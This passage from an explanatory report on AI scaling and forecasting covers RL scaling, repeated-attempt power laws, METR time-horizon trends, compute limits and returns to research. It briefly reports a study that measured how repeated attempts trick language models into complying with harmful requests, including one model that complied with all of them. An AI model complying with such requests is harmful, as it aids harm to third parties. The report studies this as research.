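Reinforcement learning without a pretrained model can follow a different curve. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents from scratch in two video games for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). The average game score did not extrapolate well, so they compared agents by how often one outscored another on the same level and converted the results to Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, an agent with ten times the compute would have odds of about 4 to 1 of outscoring the other.

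The predictions held at ten times the compute used for fitting, and at a hundred times the fitting compute they helped the team set a record in one game. But in that game the best model size did not always grow with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that no scaling law will hold for every environment.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more inference is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

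1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 99.996% after a thousand. The chance that every attempt at a single problem fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. But when researchers averaged over many problems, they often found a power law.

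*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the mix of problems. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly every problem with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it, so the share still unsolved is roughly the share with p below 1/k. If that share is proportional to (1/k)^b, average failure falls as k^(−b).

The table shows average failure for three sets of problems that all start at 50%.

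| Attempts | Every problem has p = 50% | p spread evenly from 0 to 100% (b = 1) | More problems near 0 and 100% (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Problems that the model can never solve would add a floor to the failure rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, counting an attempt on a harmful request as a success if it tricked the model into complying. In both cases, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially as attempts increased, while the average across items fell as a power law for most models. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception. It complied with every harmful request within the attempts allowed, and because no group of requests was very hard, its average failure rate fell faster than any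 power law.

The exponent thus depends on the hardest problems, whose success rates are difficult to estimate from a few attempts. After 16 attempts, a problem with a success rate of one in a thousand looks almost the same as one with a rate of one in a million. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) used published results with 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate what a forecaster with only 16 could conclude about failure after 1,000. Across four combinations of model and test, the highest failure rate consistent with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. More attempts per problem can remove this ambiguity, but adding more problems would not. With 64 attempts, the range for the two mathematics cases with the widest ranges shrank to about 3%.

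Training can also change the exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which more training data makes failure fall faster with repeated attempts, up to a limit set by the problems. Levi's rule is to spend on training until the exponent is near that limit, and then on attempts.

Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the best answer. If a model makes ten independent attempts and a copy of it makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the best answer comes from the model with ten attempts. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a lead of 400 Elo points, so independent attempts gain exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. This rate is a baseline for judging other uses of inference, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) applies it to agents on open-ended tasks. An agent that gains less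 than this by working longer would do better to start again.

### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

Developers usually plot these gains on a logarithmic compute axis, which makes exponential increases in compute look steady. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord warns that such a chart can make brute force look impressive. Repeated attempts also produce a nearly straight line between scores of about 20% and 80%, so OpenAI's chart for o1 could not show whether o1 was doing anything better than repeated attempts, though Ord guessed that it was.

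Comparing two models on such a chart can also be misleading. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, o1 scored up to 32% and o3 up to 88%. But the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord (2025) later reported that the cost estimate for a cheaper version of o3 had risen tenfold, which suggests about $30,000 per puzzle for the most expensive one. If costs fell fourfold a year, as Ord assumed, reaching $3 would take five years from $3,000 and nearly seven from $30,000.

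A fair comparison needs results from both models at the same cost. If the new model's curve is the old one shifted left, the new model reaches each score at a fixed fraction of the old cost. A steeper curve is better still, because the savings grow with difficulty. For example, a classic improvement to game-playing programs halved the exponent in the number of steps they needed, which reduces a million steps to a thousand. A higher ceiling is also better, because it allows scores that the old model could not reach at any cost.

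### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) applies this reading to OpenAI's results on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. For o1, 100 times the inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much of it. A later chart is roughly consistent with this. Between early o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning took the score from 26% to 88%.

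Ord then adds estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly one step between GPT generations, is worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference. This gives the following exchange rates.

| Gain | Pretraining | Inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 | – | × 3 | × 10 |
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | – | × 100 | × 10,000 |
| One GPT generation | × 100 | × 1,000 | × 1,000,000 |

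One reason may be that each attempt provides little information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token late in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per attempt, which is 30,000 times less per token if an attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, that rewards for partial success could provide more, and that a bit about whether a solution worked may be more useful than a bit of random web text.

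At first, scaling up reinforcement learning improved models with little extra training compute because developers were using so little for it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount, or 9%. Getting the same gain from inference would triple the compute needed for every use. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord expected leading developers to reach that point soon and wrote in October 2025 that after one more tenfold increase, gains would no longer come with little extra compute.

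### Objections and later progress

The exchange rates come from very few charts, mostly from one company, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes for o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data thin and argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, so high inference costs may not last.

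Khatri and colleagues' results also suggest that no single exchange rate applies. At their steepness of 1.70, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about 5 times the compute. That figure is not directly comparable with Ord's 10,000, because it describes one run on problems similar to those in training, with a ceiling well below 100%. But it suggests that progress may come from a series of rapid gains, with developers changing the method, the tasks or the model each time performance levels off. A larger model in the study surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

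*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) attributed the major recent gains to more reinforcement learning. In February, Ord said in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that developers probably had room for two more tenfold increases. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027.

Progress on METR's tasks sped up instead. The time horizon was doubling about every seven months when Ord wrote in 2025, and in November 2026 METR estimated that it was doubling every 3.6 months. Higher spending on inference can also lengthen the horizon, so this does not refute Ord's argument about cost. But the faster fall in OpenAI's training loss in 2026 shows that pretraining, which Ord thought had stalled, was improving too.

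The argument about budget shares seems sound whatever the exchange rate. The claim that one GPT-sized step requires a million times as much reinforcement learning is much weaker, because it multiplies several rough estimates and assumes that methods stay the same.

### How a new input starts a new regime

Suppose a capability index rises by 2.5 points each time pretraining compute doubles. It rises by 1.5 points each time reinforcement learning compute doubles, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. A developer quadruples pretraining compute each year, then switches to increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold each year. From year 5, the developer can only quadruple total compute each year, and puts all the extra compute into reinforcement learning.

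| Year | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Index gain that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 0.1 | 6.35 | – |
| 1 | 25 | 0.1 | 25.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 | 5 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 5 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 5 |
| 6 | 100 | 700 | 800 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 100 | 3,100 | 3,200 | 3.2 |

The index rises in a straight line for five years, although the input driving it changes after year 2. Between years 2 and 4, the index gains 10 points while total compute grows by only 10%. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 index points, its exponent for total compute is 0.5 up to year 2 and about 15 over the next two years. The exponent later falls towards 0.3, because nearly all the compute then goes into the input with the lower return.

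The developer could avoid this bend by increasing both inputs. Ord recommends dividing compute in proportion to the gain per doubling, which here means five eighths for pretraining and three eighths for reinforcement learning. Each doubling of the total then adds 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 points, so the exponent is 0.8, and the index rises by 8 points a year instead of 5. The new input would make the trend permanently steeper if good pretraining text does not run out and the two gains are additive.

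The gains from reinforcement learning and inference may not fully add up. Reinforcement learning made Shen and colleagues' chess models much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of solving it within 16 attempts. Part of the gain was therefore one that repeated attempts could already achieve. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

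A trend against total compute can also stay straight for a long time if a new input is added whenever an old one levels off. Ord compares this to Moore's law, a long upward trend that may consist of many stacked S-curves, and accepts that AI progress may continue in the same way. The old curves don't show whether another input will be found in time, but the newest input's share of the budget gives a rough estimate of when the trend would bend without one. For example, an input that starts at a thousandth of pretraining compute and grows tenfold a year would match that amount in three years.

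## From growth in compute to dated forecasts

To get a date from an exponent, a forecaster also needs the present output, the output that counts as a milestone, and the doubling time of the input.

1. Count the doublings of output still to come. This is log₂(Y*/Y₀), where Y₀ is the present output and Y* is the milestone.
2. Divide by the exponent b to get the number of input doublings required.
3. Multiply by the input's doubling time T.

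time to milestone = T × log₂(Y*/Y₀) / b

By November 2026 the longest time horizon among public models was about 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. A working month is about 167 hours, so a one-month horizon was 2.6 doublings away. With an exponent of 0.5, reaching it takes 5.3 doublings of compute. That would take 32 months, until mid-2029, if compute doubles every six months, or until early 2032 if it doubles once a year.

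An error in the exponent shifts the forecast dates of distant milestones more than those of near ones. If the exponent is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the wait for every milestone is 25% longer. An error in the starting level shifts every date by the same amount. If the true horizon is half the measured one, each milestone in the six-month example comes a year later.

### A model of the time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a forecast of this kind to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. It starts from the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

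They then estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, counting training and experiments but not serving customers. This took some guesswork, because they had to convert dollar figures from tax filings and other estimates into FLOP without knowing exactly which chips OpenAI used. Compute and the time horizon both rose in roughly straight lines on a logarithmic axis, with nearly the same slope.

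Their model makes three assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute. Algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, so a shortage of researchers never slows that improvement. Training and experiments each use a constant share of research compute.

Now let research compute double g times a year.

1. Training compute and experimental compute each double g times a year, because their shares are constant.
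2. Algorithms come to double the effect of training compute r × g times a year, where r is the returns to research. This follows from a standard equation in growth economics, after an adjustment period of some months.
3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the factor for algorithms, so it doubles (1 + r) × g times a year.
4. If b is the exponent from effective compute to the time horizon, the horizon doubles b × (1 + r) × g times a year.

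The model so far allows b to vary. But the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates for years, which is possible in this model only if b stayed constant while compute rose enormously. If b is constant, the horizon is a power of effective compute, and its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If g halves, the horizon's growth rate therefore halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate b at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. These give 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89, so each doubling of research compute would multiply the horizon by 1.85, close to the doubling that the nearly equal slopes imply. Almost half of the effect comes through better algorithms.

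As with Wright's law and Moore's law, steady trends can't show whether compute or simply time caused the growth. Models that share a training method but differ in compute would provide better evidence.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues found such models in Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark.

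The fit with a shared slope had an R² of 0.906 over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But the points flattened at the high end, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for their size. To correct for this, the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to work out the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. When they used those figures in place of actual compute, R² rose to 0.949.

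The adjusted slope is the 0.454 given above, so with unchanged methods, each doubling of training compute multiplies the horizon by 1.37. But some flattening remained, and a curve whose exponent shrinks as compute grows fit the data with an R² of 0.972.

This is reasonable evidence for a power law over the range tested, but it comes from only two model families, both released before developers heavily used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. The test also provides no evidence about r, because it holds algorithms fixed.

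### How much a slowdown would delay

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On these figures, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecast delays, compared with simply extending the old horizon trend, are:

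| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | about 7 years |

The delays grow for more distant milestones because more of the required doublings fall in the slow period. Suppose an output doubles twice a year for three years and once a year after that. A milestone six doublings away still arrives on time, in year 3. One eight doublings away arrives in year 5 instead of year 4, and one twelve doublings away arrives in year 9 instead of year 6. A model's horizon is shorter at 80% success than at 50%, so the same milestone is further off at 80%.

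If returns diminish, as in the curve whose exponent shrinks, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. Accounting for researchers as well as compute makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation leaves out AI systems that do the research themselves.

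### What happened to the trend

The slowdown in this scenario is mostly still to come, but the claim of proportionality has already been tested, because the time horizon began to grow faster. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the trend.

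| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original METR trend | 2019 to early 2025 | about 210 days |
| METR, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | recent | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

The levels also show a speed-up. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to 7 hours by November 2026, not 27. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months requires a doubling every 4.2 months.

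For proportionality to hold at the original ratio, growth in research compute would also have had to speed up, to about tenfold a year. No public measure shows that. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates the total capacity of AI chips in use, while Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates the capacity sold each quarter. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page gives figures for individual companies and data centres.

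| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | × 3.3 | 7 months |
| Capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | × 2.5 | 9 months |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | × 3.3 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | × 3 | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | × 4 | 6 months |

A dollar also buys more compute each year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the amount has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year and Anthropic's 6-fold. Even these rates are well below tenfold, and they include compute used to serve customers, which may be growing faster than compute used for research.

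The training compute used for individual models supports the same conclusion. Heffernan reports that compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, that trend would reach about 4 × 10^27 by mid-2026. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26, and IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that many used far less. The largest Claude models may be exceptions, and other developers may have trained bigger ones. But Anthropic's models were among the best available, so training compute can't have caused much of the gain.

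The horizon's growth rate has roughly doubled since the original trend, but the growth rate of compute has not, so the two are no longer strictly proportional. The power law in effective compute may still hold, because algorithms could have improved faster than the model allowed. The assumption that algorithms improve only in step with compute was probably wrong.

Under the power law with an exponent of 0.454, a doubling every 3.6 months requires about 160 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grew by a factor of 5, algorithmic progress would have to supply the remaining factor of 32. Whitfill and colleagues had estimated that algorithmic progress supplied a factor of 3.5 a year in the earlier period, but their 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37, so it is hard to say how unusual a factor of 32 is. The exponent may also be higher for models trained to reason, which would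 reduce the compute needed.

### How much of the speed-up comes from measurement

Part of the measured speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised the growth rate by about a quarter. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The 110 days reported in November is within the interval around the 131-day estimate, which extended down to 107 days, so it does not clearly show further acceleration during 2026.

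The statistical analysis also adds some error. In March, METR (2026) described a fix for a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The fix lowered those horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about five weeks of progress at the current pace, and changed older models' results less.

A much larger problem is the shortage of tasks that the best models fail. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range covers more than a year of progress. Lee concluded in April that the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

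A forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR shows how easily such noise can mislead. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The next month METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the software forecasts much too conservative. But in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to the original prediction. METR used newer and harder tasks for this measurement, so the comparison isn't exact, but the forecast no longer looks badly wrong.

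Correcting one flaw in the time-horizon scale makes the recent speed-up look more impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

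According to Lee's figures, models crossed most of that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes. The horizon doubled about every six months in that period. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months, on tasks where each doubling was harder. The uneven scale would therefore have made the earlier growth look faster than it was.

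Measurement can explain part of the change from 7 months to 3.6, but probably not all of it, since Epoch AI's capability index also started rising faster.

### Reinforcement learning or better algorithms

Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. This explanation fits both the faster horizon growth and the modest training compute of the Claude models.

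Reinforcement learning is a weaker explanation for 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining was improving again. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, dates the start of that improvement to GPT-5.3 and attributes almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to the stages of training after pretraining. By November, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's estimates.

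The best evidence on better algorithms comes from METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR estimates that AI-assisted research caused most of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also considered hiring, new data and a single research breakthrough as other causes. Any of them might have started the acceleration, but none could explain why it lasted, which supports METR's estimate.

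The size of the speed-up is less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests that the tests may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

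According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano give more weight to inputs. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but they leave open how much of it came from AI. METR had better access to the company's data, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the disagreement.

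Better algorithms, including better reinforcement learning, seem to be the most likely main cause. To forecast a date, forecasters now have to predict how fast algorithms will improve as well as how fast compute will grow.

### A milestone on real work

Dates also depend on the tasks and the success rate that define the milestone. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A field in which the horizon is a hundredth as long is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a lag of two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and almost four years if it doubles every seven months.

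METR also finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success. On real research tasks, the two may diverge. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on its two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026, OpenAI reported a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through each month's two figures gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
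|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The gap arises because success improved more on long tasks than the curve allows for on short ones. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also arrives at about 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success, and it gives nine minutes for Google. It calculates that horizons inferred from the capability index are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A company that needs reliable work may therefore have to wait much longer than the usual chart suggests.

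### What could stop compute from doubling

Money is the most visible limit. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months, their investment equalled 2.3% of US GDP. Three more years of growth at 118% would bring it to about a fifth of GDP, so that growth has to slow long before then.

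All of the five companies except Microsoft already invest more than their operations bring in. They can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference, and AI revenue has so far grown faster than investment. But they now depend on outside investors, whose willingness to fund them can change quickly.

If spending stopped growing, compute would still double every 21 months, given a 49% annual improvement in compute per dollar. With the original one-to-one ratio between compute and the horizon, the horizon would double at the same rate.

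AI chips are scarce too, with demand still exceeding supply according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Production can jump, as when Broadcom doubled the computing power of its chip shipments from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. But total installed capacity is the sum of past sales, so its growth rate must move towards that of sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time of installed capacity will lengthen from seven months towards nine.

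Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the total in 2025. Taking all of it would give them about two more doublings. They also need compute to serve customers, whose demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

More efficient use of chips eases this pressure. Jason Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). A forecast based on FLOP alone would miss the additional growth from efficiency.

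Power demand rises more slowly than compute because chips become more efficient. Heffernan cites a study in which the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.34-fold, which implies that power demand grew 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a one-gigawatt site would need 12 gigawatts four years later. Few places could supply that much power to one site, although developers can spread training across several. Politics may also slow construction, since many candidates in the November 2026 US elections campaigned against data centres.

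Training time also limits growth in compute. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018, also cited by Heffernan, the number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.4-fold and the length of training runs 1.5-fold. If three-month runs lengthened at this rate, they would last 15 months after four years, and their methods would be out of date by the time they finished. Without longer runs, the other two factors would increase compute only 2.4-fold a year.

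### If each doubling gets easier

Slower growth in compute would delay the milestones, but they could still come early if each doubling of the horizon required less effective compute than the last. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, allows for this. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, a METR researcher has published a simplified version that forecasts when AI will automate nearly all AI research.

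The case for such models is that a worker who can finish a one-year project needs few new skills to finish a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require many. Also, an AI that matched skilled people on projects of any length would have an infinite horizon, which a curve that doubles at a steady pace never reaches.

If effective compute grows steadily, easier doublings also take less time. Let the next doubling take T months and each one after that take a fraction q of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take

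T × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

As n grows, this approaches T / (1 − q), so the horizon passes every level before that date. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Assumption | One working month | One working year | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | never |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 | never |
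| 3.6 months, then 10% less each time | August 2027 | April 2028 | November 2029 |

The last two rows differ by only a month at the nearest milestone, so we could not distinguish them using noisy measurements before then, even though their predictions for 2029 are very different.

Forecasts with accelerating horizons have a mixed record. Horizons have recently doubled faster than once every seven months, as these forecasts would predict. But in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, models can by now complete tasks that take people months, while METR's longest measured horizon is still less than a working week. The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts.

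Doublings also show little sign of having become easier within the range researchers have measured. In Fithian's analysis, difficulty for AI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time on tasks longer than 30 minutes, so each doubling adds about the same difficulty. In the Llama and Qwen test, the line bent slightly downwards at high compute, whereas easier doublings would have bent it upwards. But those models had short horizons by current standards, and doublings might become easier only on much longer tasks.

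## Returns to research effort

Predictions of how fast algorithms will improve commonly rest on another doubling forecast: each time research input doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Software efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed for a given result, so doubling it halves that compute. In symbols,

A = a × I^r

where A is software efficiency, I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and the exponent r is the returns to research.

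The gain in efficiency lags behind the increase in research because improvements take time to accumulate.

### The Jones equation

Economists usually describe this process with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model the productivity of a whole economy:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant that depends on the units, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, after efficiency has quadrupled, the same researchers raise it half as fast in percentage terms. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth in efficiency forever.

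The parameter λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive r from these two parameters for the case in which research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, g_I and g_A:

1. The left side of the equation is constant, so A^(−β) × I^λ must be constant too.
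2. The growth of I^λ must therefore exactly offset the growth of A^β, which means that λ × g_I = β × g_A.
3. Rearranging gives g_A / g_I = λ/β. This ratio is r.

Suppose the number of researchers grows 20% a year and efficiency grows 30% a year. The number of researchers then doubles every 3.80 years and efficiency doubles every 2.64 years, so r is 3.80/2.64, or 1.44. Dividing the annual percentages gives 1.5, which is slightly too high because it ignores compounding. Over ten years, the number of researchers grows 6.2-fold and efficiency grows 13.8-fold.

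These growth rates determine only r, the ratio of λ to β. An r of 1.44 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.69, or from λ = 0.5 and β = 0.35, and the two pairs give different forecasts whenever the growth rate of research effort changes.

| Change in research input | Efficiency growth if λ = 1 | Efficiency growth if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers keep growing 20% a year | 30% a year | 30% a year |
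| The number of researchers doubles overnight | 69% a year at first | 45% a year at first |
| Hiring stops, ten years later | 10% a year | 15% a year |

### Current and cumulative research

Some forecasters define r by current research input and others by cumulative input, meaning all the research done so far. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses cumulative input, which makes the relation resemble Wright's law, with cumulative research in place of cumulative production.

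Solving the Jones equation shows how the two definitions are related. Between any two dates, A^β rises in proportion to the sum of I^λ over those years. If λ is 1, that sum is the number of researcher-years. Once efficiency is far above its starting level, A is roughly proportional to the cumulative sum raised to the power 1/β, which equals r when λ is 1.

Both definitions give the same r if research has grown exponentially for a long time, because the total is then a fixed multiple of current input. With 20% annual growth, it is about 5.5 times the current year's input. The definitions can disagree in three situations:

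- The count starts too late. If a forecaster in the example counts only the last five years of research, the total is growing by about 36% a year instead of 20%. The estimate of r falls from 1.44 to 0.86.
- Research stops growing. Cumulative input continues to rise, but current input does not, so dividing by its growth rate gives no answer.
- Researchers duplicate work. If λ is 0.5, ten researchers working for ten years achieve about three times as much as 100 working for one year, although both groups contribute 100 researcher-years.

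### Estimates from other fields and from software

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2017 version, they calculated that chip density had grown about 35% a year for almost half a century, while research productivity (the growth rate divided by the number of researchers) had fallen 6.8% a year.

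r can be high even when research productivity is falling. Since density grew at a steady 35% a year, the number of researchers must have risen at the same 6.8% a year that their productivity fell. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of researchers came with about five doublings of density.

The returns look much lower for the US economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues measured research input as spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the wages of skilled workers. This input rose 23-fold after the 1930s, but productivity growth did not speed up. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease treatments. Across a sample of firms, it fell by about 10% a year.

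The main estimates for software come from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The best data are for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI used the number of tests as the research input and converted gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing time. For four other fields, it had only an average rate of progress and the number of authors who published relevant work.

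| Field | Measure of progress | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | productivity | 0.32 (0.25 in Epoch AI's replication) |
| Computer chess | efficiency of Stockfish | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Linear programming | efficiency of solvers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | training efficiency | 1.4 (90% interval: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | data needed to learn | 1.6 |
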